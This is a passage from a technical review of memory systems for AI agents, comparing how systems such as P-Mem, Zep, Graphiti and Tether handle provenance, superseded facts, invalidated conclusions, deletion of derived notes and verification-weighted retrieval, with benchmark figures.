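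| Agent Zero | Adds a new event | Origin, time and evidence pointer |

MemGPT, a 2023 system in which the model moves text in and out of its own context window, stores everything but organizes little of it. A person could find message 212 in its log, but the log doesn't link that message to a later conclusion. The row for Mem0 is out of date because Mem0's current version adds records instead of overwriting them.

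Zep comes closest to the older theory because it keeps the outdated fact and a link to the original conversation. In Kwon's test, an agent could have used that link to recover the speakers missing from Zep's facts. But an agent that sees only a fact stated confidently has little reason to follow the link.

Supermemory's links show whether one memory updates, extends or derives from another. But a model infers these links, and Zhu and Wu point out that Supermemory does not report how often they are correct. One wrong "updates" link could make a current prescription look obsolete. ByteRover has a language model curate every entry and give a reason for each operation. Its developers concede that the cost "may be prohibitive" when a lot of new information arrives.

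A system can also record a memory's source without checking the memory against it. Wang and colleagues rated seven memory systems, including MemGPT and Mem0, and found that all of them at least partly supported writing and retrieving memories. None fully handled conflicts between memories or fully checked a memory against its evidence. The researchers had no independent second rater, but their results fit the table, where most of the effort goes into keeping history.

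### Tracing a wrong answer

Suppose the assistant recommends ibuprofen to the user who takes warfarin. The wrong answer looks the same whatever caused it, but each cause needs a different repair. Good records let a developer find the cause. If the prompt contained the warfarin note, the model failed to use it. If the store held the note but the search didn't return it, the ranking is at fault. If the note is missing from the store, the history should show whether a later update removed it or the system never wrote it.

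In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can trace a failure to its cause. They modified four memory systems, including Mem0, to log every operation with its inputs and outputs and link the operations into a graph. The team then collected failures, and five members found the cause of 160 of them. The cause is the earliest operation that went wrong although everything before it was correct, and for which a fix would have led to the right answer if all later steps had worked properly.

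The researchers gave GPT-5.4 each failed case in three ways. In the first, it received the whole log at once. In the second, it followed the graph's links one operation at a time. In the third, it searched the log as text with the links removed.

| Method | Right type of error | Right operation | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log all at once | 52% | 19% | 1.2 million |
| Following links | 54% | 38% | 1.9 million |
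| Searching text without links | 54% | 46% | 0.3 million |

Detailed logs help, but the links between operations matter less than the theory suggests. Overall, searching the text found more of the faulty operations than following links did, at about a sixth of the cost, but the results varied by system. With Mem0, following links found 59% of the faulty operations, compared with 55% for text search and 5% for reading the whole log at once. With EverMemOS, another memory system, following links found only 8%, compared with 35% for text search.

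Newer models will probably do better, since GPT-5.4 did much better than the older GPT-4.1 mini, which found 14% at best. Even imperfect diagnoses were useful, and performance rose by up to 7.6 points when Deng and colleagues used them to rewrite the memory systems' prompts automatically. But the method needs the correct answer to find the relevant messages, so it can explain a mistake only after someone has noticed it.

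A log can also show that a particular note was in the prompt, but it can't prove that the note caused the answer, because the model might have given the same answer without it. Wang and colleagues recommend building agents so that developers can test this by replaying a run with one item changed. They argue that this is a better use of money than logging every token. Deng and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive to replay everything that follows an early memory error. Rerunning only the final answer without the suspect note costs far less and would settle many cases where the note was in the prompt.

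Investigators also need to know that nobody has edited the log. Wang and colleagues found no reports of signing or other tamper protection in the tracing systems they reviewed. Such protection matters most when a hospital or software vendor holds the only copy of a log that might show the organization made a mistake.

### Accurate records of wrong facts

Provenance shows where a claim came from, but a well-documented source can still be wrong. Suppose a nurse swaps the labels on two blood samples. An accredited laboratory then reports another patient's kidney result under Maria's name, with the correct date, method and signature. The agent copies the result exactly and links it correctly to the dose.

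A better record of those steps wouldn't reveal the swap, and the laboratory's good reputation might even discourage someone from repeating the test. A second sample could reveal the swap, or a doctor could notice that the result doesn't fit Maria's history. Once someone discovers the swap, the derivation links show which doses relied on the swapped sample.

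## Facts that have been replaced

Suppose an agency's assistant has noted that a client's budget is $30,000. The client raises it to $50,000, then a week later says the increase was a mistake. In a key-value store, writing $50,000 erased the $30,000, so the assistant can delete the wrong figure but can't restore the earlier one.

A vector store keeps all three messages and has the opposite problem. If someone asks about the client's budget, "The client's budget is $30,000" may well match the question better than "They've gone up to $50,000". The assistant then quotes the old figure, even though the new one is stored too.

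### How often the old value comes back

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested a vector store on 468 facts that had changed, such as people's jobs and sports teams. In one of its examples, the cyclist Peter Sagan moved from Bora-Hansgrohe to TotalEnergies. A question about Sagan's current team matches the old and new statements about equally well, because both name Sagan and the question names neither team. The vector store ranked an outdated value first for 53% of questions, which is close to chance.

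Reordering the top two matches by date, newest first, put the current value first 93% of the time. But when a small language model, Qwen2.5 14B, answered from the top five results, this reordering lowered its accuracy from 56% to 33%. The old statements were still in the prompt, and nothing there showed which was newer. When Murshed added the year beside each statement, the model scored 96% with or without the reordering. Replacing old versions in the store gave 98% accuracy without dates in the prompt.

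Showing dates is therefore an easy fix for facts with reliable dates, as long as the search finds the newest version, which gets harder as the number of versions grows. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, re-ranking the top two matches put the current value first only 53% of the time.

### How P-Mem keeps the old value

Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, describe P-Mem, a September 2026 system meant to combine the benefits of overwriting and keeping everything. When a message arrives, P-Mem determines which value is current and keeps any value it replaces.

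P-Mem stores each message as an evidence node, with its source and time. A language model extracts facts from the message, and each fact becomes a version node with a name such as `client_budget`, a value, a status and the period when it applied. Each version node links to its evidence and, through a supersession link, to any version it replaced. Each name has at most one current value, which the agent normally sees.

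To add a fact, the model chooses one of six operations:

| Operation | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACCEPT | A new value replaces the current one | The new value becomes current and the old one is marked superseded |
| REJECT | The current value was wrong | It is marked contradicted, and the corrected value (or the previous one, if there is no correction) becomes current |
| CONTEST | Two reports disagree and neither clearly takes precedence | The current value stays but is flagged, with the other stored as an alternative |
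| RESOLVE | New evidence settles the disagreement | The chosen value becomes current and the others are marked contradicted |
| REVOKE | Someone withdraws the current value | It is marked revoked and the previous value returns |
| NOOP | A message supports the current value | The message is added as evidence |

The client's budget would go through three steps:

| Message | Operation | Status of $30,000 | Status of $50,000 |
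|---|---|---|---|
| "The budget is $30,000" | ACCEPT | Current | – |
| "They've raised it to $50,000" | ACCEPT | Superseded | Current |
| "The increase was a mistake" | REVOKE | Current | Revoked |

At the last step, the software follows the supersession link from $50,000 back to $30,000. The client doesn't have to repeat the old figure, and no model has to work it out. The record of $50,000 also remains, so an employee who prepared a quote that week can show where the figure came from. (This becomes a drawback when someone asks the agency to delete their data. Qin and Lu note that the system would then have to erase the nodes, their embeddings and any values derived from them.)

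Restoring the previous value isn't always right, though. Suppose "takes warfarin" replaced "takes no regular medicines", and the user later says, "I checked the box, and it isn't warfarin." Going back to the earlier value would record that the user takes nothing, when they are evidently taking something. It would be safer to leave the value blank and ask.

P-Mem's rollback also starts from the current value. If the budget had risen again to $60,000 before the client withdrew the $50,000 figure, undoing the latest change would remove the wrong number. Qin and Lu tested only withdrawals of the current value.

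### What the links add

Qin and Lu tested corrections in 140 simulated household scenarios. One message gave an object's location, a second wrongly said the object had moved, and a later one retracted the second without repeating the original location. P-Mem recovered that location every time. The overwriting system never did, but it was P-Mem with its old values deleted, so it had no record of the location to recover.

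A plain store of messages did nearly as well as P-Mem. It recovered the location in 98% of cases when the correction came immediately and in 92% when 32 unrelated events came first. Keeping the original text therefore provides most of the benefit, but the link makes recovery more reliable.

In another test, each object moved up to eight times, and the moves of four other objects were mixed in. P-Mem gave the right current location 100% of the time, however many moves there were. The plain store's accuracy fell from 100% after one move to 25% after eight. It usually found the right messages, but it listed them by similarity and without dates. Numbering them in order of arrival raised the score to 64%, and supplying only the relevant moves in the right order raised it to 94%. Much of P-Mem's advantage here came from recording the order of moves, which a flat store can also do.

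The results on ordinary conversations are weaker evidence for supersession links. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, P-Mem answered 52.6% of 500 questions correctly, and HippoRAG-v2, a graph-based retrieval system, answered 50.8%. That difference is too small to show which system is better, and P-Mem didn't use the links in this test. It only searched individual messages by similarity.

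Qin and Lu also report results on the benchmark's 78 questions about facts that had changed:

| System | Correct | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS, a rival memory system | 60.3% | 19.4% |
| P-Mem, searching messages | 69.2% | 23.6% |
| P-Mem, searching messages and dropping replaced ones | 65.4% | 10.9% |
| P-Mem, reading only its stored current values | 52.6% | 33.3% |
| The same, with a larger model extracting the facts | 61.5% | 20.4% |

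(The last two rows come from a second round of scoring, in which the two P-Mem rows above them changed by at most one question.)

The drop from 19.4% to 10.9% comes from comparing P-Mem with a different system. Compared with P-Mem's own plain search, removing replaced messages cut outdated answers by more than half but also lost some correct ones. When the question arrived, P-Mem used a model to check whether pairs of retrieved messages gave different values for the same thing, then removed the older message. Here too, it didn't rely on stored links.

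That step can also remove messages the agent needs. Answering a question such as "How many films have I watched?" requires several messages that look like updates to one another. Applying the step to all 500 questions cut accuracy from 52.6% to 45.6%.

The best evidence for deciding in advance which value is current comes from questions that join several facts. Qin and Lu used a stream of 455 short facts, many of which replaced earlier ones. On questions that needed one fact, P-Mem scored 95% and a flat store with numbered facts scored 94%. On questions that joined several facts, P-Mem scored 41% and the flat store 14%. With P-Mem, the model didn't have to work out which value was current at every step. The advantage nearly vanished in a stream of 18,332 facts, where the scores were 11% and 8%.

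### The same fact under another name

The system can create a supersession link only if it recognizes that two messages concern the same thing. One message may mention a "5K PB" and another a "personal best over 5 km". If the model files them under separate names, both race times remain marked as current.

P-Mem compares the embeddings of the two names. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.72, it prompts a model to judge whether they mean the same thing. In the stream of 455 facts, the model had created 346 names for 239 attributes. This check reduced them to 307, but many duplicates remained.

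P-Mem had more trouble with natural conversation. Even with the larger extraction model, it stored an average of only 1.12 facts per name, so most updates had no earlier fact to replace. Merging names more readily cut outdated answers from 20.4% to 13.0%, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 57.7% as the system merged facts that didn't belong together.

Murshed tested a similar problem by shortening names after their first use, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. A store that matched facts by cosine similarity ranked the current value first for 86% of questions when every statement used the full name, but for 51% with short names. Simple name-matching software with a list of full names reached 71%, and 83% when it also matched the name in the question. A language model without the list reached 46%. Hospitals and law firms already have lists of patients, drugs and clients, so they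 should use those lists instead of relying on a model to infer the names.

The system can also miss the update. In one LongMemEval conversation, a figure rose from $350,000 to $400,000 during an aside about looking forward to owning a home. P-Mem's small extraction model stored neither amount, while the larger model stored both. A search of the original messages found the update, which is another reason to keep the conversation as well as the extracted facts.

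### Validity dates in Zep and Graphiti

Zep and Graphiti record both when a fact was true and when the system learned about it. Each relation has four dates, as Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Zep*. Suppose the agent hears on 5 January that Alice manages the Berlin office. On 20 March, it hears that she left Berlin on 1 March to run the Madrid office.

| Fact | True from | True until | Stored | Marked as ended |
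|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice manages the Berlin office | 5 January | 1 March | 5 January | 20 March |
| Alice manages the Madrid office | 1 March | – | 20 March | – |

The first two dates show that Alice worked in Madrid on 10 March. The other two show that the agent's memory still listed her in Berlin that day. A reviewer could then tell whether the agent ignored the move or had no record of it.

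A language model creates these dates by comparing a new relation with similar existing ones. If they conflict and their periods overlap, Graphiti ends the old relation on the date the new one began. The accuracy of the dates depends on how well the model reads the text. For example, Alice may have run Berlin for years, but the extraction prompt has the model use the message's date for any fact stated in the present tense. In July 2026, Zep's *More accurate fact validity dates* announced changes to this process, including that Zep no longer marks a fact invalid because of a soft deadline.

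Recording an end date only helps if the search uses it. In a smaller test with 150 facts, Murshed found that Graphiti marked the old value as ended in 157 of 179 replacements. But its default search returned ended facts alongside current ones, and put the current value first only 35% of the time. Placing facts still marked valid at the top of the results raised this to 83%, and raised the accuracy of a model answering from those results from 59% to 89%. Developers who use Graphiti should therefore turn on its validity filter.

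The commercial product can also put the validity dates in the prompt, which should help the model choose. In Rasmussen and colleagues' own test on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, GPT-4o scored 83% with Zep and 78% with the full conversation, while the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 74% and 77%. The test had 78 questions, so the differences are only about four questions for GPT-4o and two for GPT-4o mini.

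Graphiti also lacks P-Mem's rollback. In Qin and Lu's correction test, Graphiti kept the original location in every case but never recovered it, because it has no operation to reopen a relation marked as ended.

### Late reports and casual remarks

P-Mem treats whatever arrives last as current. *Time and Space* (2026), a paper on memory for personal agents, points out that this fails when older information arrives late. A hospital might receive February's kidney test before January's, which was delayed at another laboratory. When January's result arrived, P-Mem would replace the newer result with the older one.

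Murshed simulated late reports for a system that overwrites a stored value whenever a new report arrives. With no late reports, the system ranked the current value first for 97% of questions. The score fell to 73% when a quarter of the facts had an old report arriving last, and to 49% when half did. The store held only one value for each fact, so the agent had no contradiction to notice. Replacing a value only when the new one had a later date kept the score at 97%, but that rule failed just as badly when Murshed scrambled the dates.

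Graphiti has the dates it would need to handle late reports, but Rasmussen and colleagues write that it "consistently prioritizes new information" based on when the system received it. ElephantBroker also relies on arrival time. Lupascu and Lupascu say it treats an old fact as valid until it stores the replacement, even if the change happened weeks earlier.

A casual remark can also replace a verified fact. Suppose a pharmacist has confirmed that a patient takes 5 mg of warfarin, and the patient later says, "I think I'm on 10 now." P-Mem's model may choose ACCEPT, which makes 10 mg current. Qin and Lu acknowledge that the model doesn't consider how authoritative a source is, so an untrusted statement can replace a trusted one. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds the same gap more widely, noting that stores with validity dates work for a single writer but don't determine which source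 to trust when there are several.

P-Mem's CONTEST operation could prevent this if fixed code required it whenever an unverified remark contradicted a verified value. The dose would stay at 5 mg, with 10 mg recorded as an alternative, and the assistant could ask the pharmacist. Ignoring the patient would also be a mistake, because a doctor may have raised the dose that morning. In Qin and Lu's test of conflicting reports, P-Mem flagged every conflict and gave the right answer 98% of the time after a later check settled it, compared with 57% for a plain store.

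## Conclusions whose grounds no longer hold

Supersession links connect old and new values of the same fact. But a new fact can also undermine a conclusion about something else, and the message that reports it may not mention that conclusion.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that checks software before publishing it. In the first session, it checks a library called grouse, a model called aspen that the library uses, and onyx, the cryptographic key that signs the model. All three pass, and the memory system stores the results. In session 23, the user mentions a security notice that revokes the onyx key but doesn't mention aspen or grouse. In session 29, the user asks the assistant to publish grouse. The assistant finds the note "Library grouse v2 passed verification" and publishes the library without checking it again.

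Grouse would now fail the same check, because it depends on a key that nobody should trust. Yet every note in the store, including this one, was accurate when the system wrote it.

### When a check still counts

Wang and colleagues define when an object passes at time $t$:

$$\text{pass}_t(v) = \text{own}_t(v) \wedge \bigwedge_{u:\, v \to u} \text{pass}_t(u)$$

Here $v$ is one version of an object, and each $u$ is something it directly depends on. The term $\text{own}_t(v)$ is true if nothing is wrong with $v$ itself, and $\wedge$ means "and". So $v$ passes only if nothing is wrong with it and every $u$ passes. Since the same rule applies to each $u$, one failure spreads to everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. After the notice, onyx fails because of a problem with onyx itself, aspen fails because of onyx, and grouse fails because of aspen.

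### Why the agent can't tell

Suppose there are two copies of the assistant's memory. One includes a note that the key onyx has failed, and the other doesn't, because in that world onyx still works. When the user asks each assistant to publish grouse, each searches its memory and finds nothing about onyx.

Both assistants now have the same text, so they will make the same decision, or make it equally often if there is some randomness. Publishing is wrong in the first case and refusing is wrong in the second, so the only way to avoid both mistakes is to run the check again, which memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

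This argument applies to any memory that returns its notes exactly as stored. A more capable model doesn't solve the problem, because the evidence isn't in the text it reads. Returning more notes helps only until the store grows or the chain gets longer. The remaining options are to change the note about grouse before the agent reads it, or to fetch the notes about everything grouse depends on.

This was common in Wang and colleagues' tests. With a flat memory, the agent relied on an outdated pass for 975 objects without checking them. For 657 of these, the search had returned nothing about the failure, and the agent published 645. For the other 318, the prompt included at least one note about the failed item, but the agent still published 199. So failed retrieval caused most of the mistakes, but the model also often failed to connect the facts in its prompt.

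### How Tether works

Wang and colleagues propose Tether, a flat memory with one extra field. After each session, a language model reads the conversation and about ten related notes, then updates the store. When it records the result of a check, it also lists the exact versions that the result depends on. The model can often copy these derivation links from a build log that the user has just pasted in.

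When the agent later searches its memory, ordinary code follows these links through the whole store, not only through the notes that the search returned. If anything a result depends on has failed, or a newer version of it exists, the code changes "passed" to "not established" in the agent's copy of the note. In the grouse example, the result is as follows:

| Object | Stored result | Depends on | What the agent would read in session 29 |
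|---|---|---|---|
| onyx v4 | Failed | – | Failed |
| aspen v3 | Passed | onyx v4 | Not established |
| grouse v2 | Passed | aspen v3 | Not established |

This shows that the agent has to check grouse again, even if its search returned only the last row. Following the links takes a fraction of a millisecond and needs no language model. The stored result doesn't change, so the pass counts again if its support is restored.

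This is reason maintenance, the method from the 1970s, with a language model writing down the reasons. Other recent memory systems follow such links too. In *MemTX* (2026), each record links to the records it came from. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that withdraws everything affected by a change before trying to rebuild any of it, so the agent can't use an outdated item in the meantime. But both systems need software to declare the links and someone to report which record has failed, while Tether has to find the links and the failed records in ordinary conversation.

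### The FALLOUT benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested Tether on FALLOUT, a program that generates long simulated histories about software, research projects and manufacturing. A language model plays the user but isn't told what the test is for. The checking tool reports whether an object passes, but not why. Failures arrive at least five sessions after the checks they undermine, and each notice names only the item that failed. Every memory system receives the same conversations.

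The main test had 720 requests covering 2,903 objects. The agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and was told to reuse what was established in its memory and check only the rest. Among objects that depended, directly or indirectly, on something that had failed, the middle column below gives the share that the agent published anyway.

| Memory | Published despite an upstream failure | Checks per object |
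|---|---|---|
| None; the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |
| Flat, discarding all earlier passes after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| A-MEM | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Flat, with the whole store in view | 25% | 0.30 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| Flat | 62% | 0.27 |

Tether was almost as safe as checking everything and used 37% fewer checks. It avoided checks on objects that no failure had affected, which the agent checked only 15% of the time. Discarding every pass after any failure was just as safe, but it made the agent recheck nearly all of those objects, so it used 32% more checks than Tether. In real use, where new failures keep occurring, that method would come close to checking everything.

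Letting the flat memory's writer and reader see the whole store cut its unsafe rate from 62% to 25%, but made the memory section of the prompt eight times as long. The remaining 25% comes partly from failures the writer never recorded properly and partly from the model's trouble following a chain. It cannot come from retrieval, because the reader already sees the whole store.

Graphiti and A-MEM look fairly safe mainly because the agent rarely relied on them to skip checks. In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues told the agent to publish anything its memory showed as passing. It then published 37% of the objects with upstream failures when using A-MEM, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether. Graphiti ends an old fact when a new one contradicts it, but "onyx is revoked" doesn't contradict "grouse passed". It also stores facts as links between two entities, and a notice about a revoked key may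 mention only one entity. Of 240 reported or discovered revocations, 56 left no fact in Graphiti about the failed item.

The saving also has to outweigh the work of keeping the memory. Wang and colleagues calculate that Tether beats checking everything only if one check takes the equivalent of more than about 5,400 tokens, or less if the agent uses the same memory for many requests. The agent should just repeat a quick database lookup, which takes far less than that, and use Tether for checks that take far more, such as a laboratory test or an hour of an expert's work.

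### Real notices and a weaker result

FALLOUT is synthetic, and the people who built it also built Tether, so they ran a second test with 24 real security advisories for software written in Go, using real library versions and dependency files. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a recheck, the agent published 62% of the objects with upstream failures when using flat memory and none when using Tether.

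Tether did less well when the user mentioned an advisory in passing. These advisories give a range of affected versions, and the model that writes the memory usually didn't mark the individual versions as failed. With either memory, the agent then published about two thirds of the objects that the advisory covered directly. Tether still stopped everything further downstream, but only because it has a rule that withdraws passes when newer versions of the software are on record, as they already were here. Without that rule, the agent would have published 54% of those downstream objects too. The rule also withdraws passes that are still good. Running the check again doesn't clear the warning, so the agent has to repeat the check every time.

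Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, found a smaller benefit from following links. Their system marks conclusions as needing verification when something they depend on changes. For example, when a hotel sells out, the system marks the recommendation to book it. Turning this off raised wrong answers from 3 to 11 out of 300, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. But each case had only six earlier memories and the prompt had room for five, so most of the evidence fit anyway. Links should matter more in a large store, where a change and the conclusion it affects rarely appear in the same prompt.

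### Why not show the agent the links?

Wang and colleagues also tried giving the agent the whole chain, using the same stored links, and letting it decide. The note about grouse was still marked "passed", but it came with the notes about aspen and onyx. The agent published 2.6% of the objects with upstream failures, compared with 0.3% when the code withdrew the pass, and its prompts used 55% more tokens, though it used slightly fewer checks (0.56 per object instead of 0.63).

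This is probably because the agent still had to notice the failure, follow the chain and overrule a note marked "passed", which it had often failed to do when both facts were in its prompt. When code changes the note first, the agent has nothing to overrule. But 2.6% is still far better than 62%, so most of the benefit comes from getting the right notes into the prompt.

Saving the withdrawn results permanently was also less safe, at 2.0%. The model that updates the memory then treated "not established" in old notes as something someone had stated, and left more of the failed objects marked as passing. Tether avoids this by recomputing the withdrawals for each search instead of storing them.

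By default, Graphiti returns facts already marked as ended, which can also lead to unsafe actions. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an old company policy and the one that replaced it. Graphiti, and Mem0 with one setting changed, returned both policies. They ranked the revoked policy first in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Checking where the revoked policy came from wouldn't have helped, since the organization had written it.

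### When links are missing

In the main FALLOUT test, the user stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the check. Real conversations are less tidy, so Wang and colleagues also tried separating the two:

| When the user stated the dependency | Links recorded | Published despite an upstream failure |
|---|---|---|
| With the check | 100% | 0.6% |
| In a separate session before the check | 84% | 9.4% |
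| In a separate session after the check | 66% | 22.1% |

When the dependency came first, Tether recorded the link if and only if its search returned the earlier note. The retrieval problem therefore now occurred when notes were written rather than when they were read. When the dependency came later, the model had to add a link to an old result, but it often stored the dependency as a separate fact instead. Missing links caused nearly all the harm. The agent published only 1 of 370 failing objects whose chain was complete, compared with 40 of 81 where a link was missing.

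Flat memory was much worse in all three conditions, at 58% to 63%. But A-MEM and Graphiti stayed at 2% to 3%, because the agent checked almost everything. Wang and colleagues recommend that an agent check almost everything when its links may be incomplete and a single failure would be unacceptable.

Weaker models also miss links. When Qwen3.5-27B wrote the memory and acted on it, the agent published 11% of the objects with upstream failures, compared with 30% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 0.6% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Missing links caused about half of the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B errors, and in the other half the model had never recorded the failure itself. With flat memory, the rates were much higher, at 84% for Qwen3.5-27B and 78% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

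These tests, like *MEME*, leave out unstated dependencies. *MemDerive* (2026), a benchmark of facts that an agent must infer from other records, found that current memory systems rarely update the conclusions that such implicit changes affect.

### When a conclusion has other support

The pass rule requires every dependency to hold. This suits signing keys, but a conclusion can have more than one possible basis, as with the safe dose for Maria. If the laboratory retracted her kidney test, Tether would withdraw the claim even though the pharmacist's sign-off still supported it. This mistake is safe but leads to an unnecessary check.

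The opposite rule keeps a conclusion as long as any of its sources survives. This is dangerous, because Maria's weight alone can't show that the dose is safe. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a rule of this kind in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* and found that it kept wrong conclusions that depended on several sources at once.

Chae and colleagues' own solution is to record a certificate, a set of sources that is enough to guarantee the conclusion regardless of the other sources. For Maria's dose, either the sign-off alone or the weight and kidney test together would be a certificate. If the system recorded the sign-off, retracting the kidney test wouldn't affect the claim. If it recorded the weight and kidney test, it would respond to the retraction by recalculating the claim from all three sources, and the sign-off would restore it. They prove that this method keeps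 every conclusion consistent with the current facts, assuming that the rules and dependencies don't change, the agent applies the rules correctly, and it can see all the sources when it recalculates.

One test of the idea used an assistant that answered yes-or-no questions about invented companies. Some facts about the companies were later corrected, but only about a quarter of the conclusions downstream of a correction were wrong. Recording certificates, or letting a language model choose the supporting facts, gave almost the same accuracy as recording every link and required 44% to 57% fewer recalculations. In the longest chains, the model's choices left out about half of the downstream conclusions but reached at least 95% of the wrong ones. Random links, matched in number and accuracy, reached only about two thirds of the wrong ones.

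In this test, having a language model choose the facts used about 100,000 tokens per test history with one model and 12,500 with another, but saved at most about 2,500. However, after Chae and colleagues corrected a fact, later answers were right 90.7% of the time when they left an outdated conclusion in memory, compared with 99.6% when they removed it.

### Deleting everything derived from a message

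Derivation links are also useful when a user asks an agent to forget something. Suppose a user tells an agent their new door code. That evening, the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate note containing the code. A week later, it uses the summary to update the user's profile. If the user then deletes the original message, up to three copies of the code remain.

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted secret codes in 50 chat histories and then deleted the codes from the raw messages. The codes could still be recovered from the summaries in about 20% of cases, the same rate as with no deletion. In most of the other cases, the summary had never included the code. Rewriting, deleting or redacting the affected summaries brought the rate to zero.

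With derivation links, the system can find those copies. It starts from the deleted message and collects every note that lists the message as a source, then every note that lists one of those, until it finds no more. For the door code, this leads to the summary, the separate note and the profile. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AfterDeleteBench*, using a setup where summaries copied messages word for word. When they deleted only the original message, a single question recovered the secret about two thirds of the time. When they followed the links and removed or rebuilt every affected summary, no secret was recoverable, though their links were complete by design.

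Deletion needs more links than repair does. A certificate can leave out any source that the conclusion doesn't need, but a summary may still repeat a detail from that source. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, therefore list everything the model could see when it wrote a note as a source of that note. They planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations, had a language model write the memory, deleted the secrets and then searched all the remaining files as an attacker would:

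| What the system erased | Secrets that leaked |
|---|---|
| The message only | 67 of 71 |
| The message and notes linked to it by similarity | 13 of 71 (the topic only) |
| The message and every note written with it in view | 0 of 71 |

Their system encrypts each note with a key that depends on the keys of its sources. Destroying the message's key makes everything derived from it unreadable, including copies in old backups that the system could never find. Ordinary deletion can leave data behind. Ameur and colleagues read the code of Mem0 version 2.2.1 and found that deleting a memory writes its old text into a history table.

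The drawback is that the system also erases notes that have nothing to do with the secret. If a note draws on $f$ messages and the user deletes a random share $p$ of all messages, the chance that the note survives is about

$$(1-p)^f$$

When a user deletes 1% of messages, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one based on 100 has a 37% chance. In the test, summaries of whole sessions also drew on earlier summaries, so deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of the derived notes. When the model wrote notes from four messages at a time, the loss was 3.8%. Writing notes from short excerpts also led to better answers in a test with a smaller model, so it is a sensible default for any agent that has to honor deletion requests. The system can also rewrite the lost notes from the remaining messages.

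Current products are far from this standard. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget something. To pass, a system had to remove the information, resist attempts to extract it and keep its unrelated memories. No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests, and most passed none.

Even perfect provenance links miss records that reveal a secret without being derived from it. Suppose a user deletes a message about a colleague's hidden interest in a supplier. A contract may still name the supplier, a public filing may name its owner, and a dinner booking may show that the owner is married to the colleague. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) constructed 456 secrets of this kind in *MemCut*. After they deleted each secret and everything derived from it, a model given the remaining evidence could still work out 85% to 99%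 of the secrets. That is close to a worst case, because the researchers planted enough evidence to infer each secret and gave the model exactly the right records. But even when the assistant had to search for the records itself, it still reached the right answer for 57% to 60% of the secrets in the simplest store. To forget such a secret, the system would have to work out which remaining records imply it and delete some that the user never mentioned.

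## Using source and verification status to answer

An agent can stop relying on a fact once someone has revoked it, but nobody has revoked or checked most stored facts. When a question arrives, a memory system that records each fact's source and status can use them to rank better-supported facts higher, leave out unsupported ones, or return to the original text. It can also show the source and status to the model and let it decide which facts to rely on.

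### Ranking by verification

ElephantBroker uses verification to rank notes. A language model gives each fact it extracts a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software later multiplies that score by a number that depends on the fact's verification status. A fact has a status only if it has a claim, a separate record that collects the evidence for it.

| Status | How a fact gets it | Multiplier |
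|---|---|---|
| Supervisor-verified | A person signs off on it | 1.0 |
| Tool-supported | A tool's output confirms it | 0.9 |
| No claim recorded | Nobody has opened a claim | 0.8 |
| Self-supported | It has other evidence, such as another stored fact | 0.7 |
| Unverified | It has a claim but no evidence | 0.5 |

Lupascu and Lupascu don't explain why a fact with no claim gets a multiplier of 0.8. Oddly, opening a claim to check the fact lowers it to 0.5, and linking the claim to another stored fact raises it only to 0.7. A remark that nobody has questioned therefore outranks an equally confident one that someone has begun to check. Most remarks probably get 0.8, since the extraction process in the paper stores facts without opening claims.

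This could push the warfarin note back out of the prompt. With the personal-assistant weights, it took the last place with a score only 0.04 points above the ibuprofen note's. Suppose both notes have a confidence of 0.8 and no claims, and a nurse opens a claim on the warfarin note, meaning to check it with the pharmacy. Confidence has a weight of 0.3 in this profile, so the note's score falls by 0.3 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.072 points. That is more than its lead, so the ibuprofen note replaces it again. Giving facts without claims the same 0.5 multiplier as unverified ones would avoid this.

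A modest difference in similarity can also outweigh verification. Take an unverified fact with a confidence of 0.9, and a tool-supported fact with a confidence of 0.6 and one evidence reference. The multipliers turn these scores into 0.45 and 0.54, so the tool-supported fact leads by 0.09. It also earns points for its evidence, which ElephantBroker measures as the number of references divided by a maximum (five in the research profile and two in the coding profile). Dividing the total advantage by the weight on similarity to the latest message gives the lead in similarity that would cancel it:

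$$\text{Research: } \frac{0.8 \times 0.09 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{5}}{0.8} \approx 0.32 \qquad \text{Coding: } \frac{0.3 \times 0.09 + 0.2 \times \frac{1}{2}}{1.5} \approx 0.085$$

The table gives the same figure for all five profiles, treating the other terms as equal. In the last column, the unchecked fact has no claim, so its multiplier is 0.8.

| Profile | Lead needed by an unverified fact | Lead needed by a fact with no claim |
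|---|---|---|
| Managerial | 0.398 | 0.205 |
| Research | 0.315 | 0.045 |
| Worker | 0.143 | 0.060 |
| Personal assistant | 0.094 | 0.013 |
| Coding | 0.085 | 0.031 |

In Kwon's test with Alice, rewording alone changed similarity by up to 0.05. In three of the five profiles, a change that large would be enough to rank a fact without a claim above a verified one. If the system has recorded that the two facts contradict each other and the unchecked one is added to the prompt first, the contradiction penalty may keep the verified one out.

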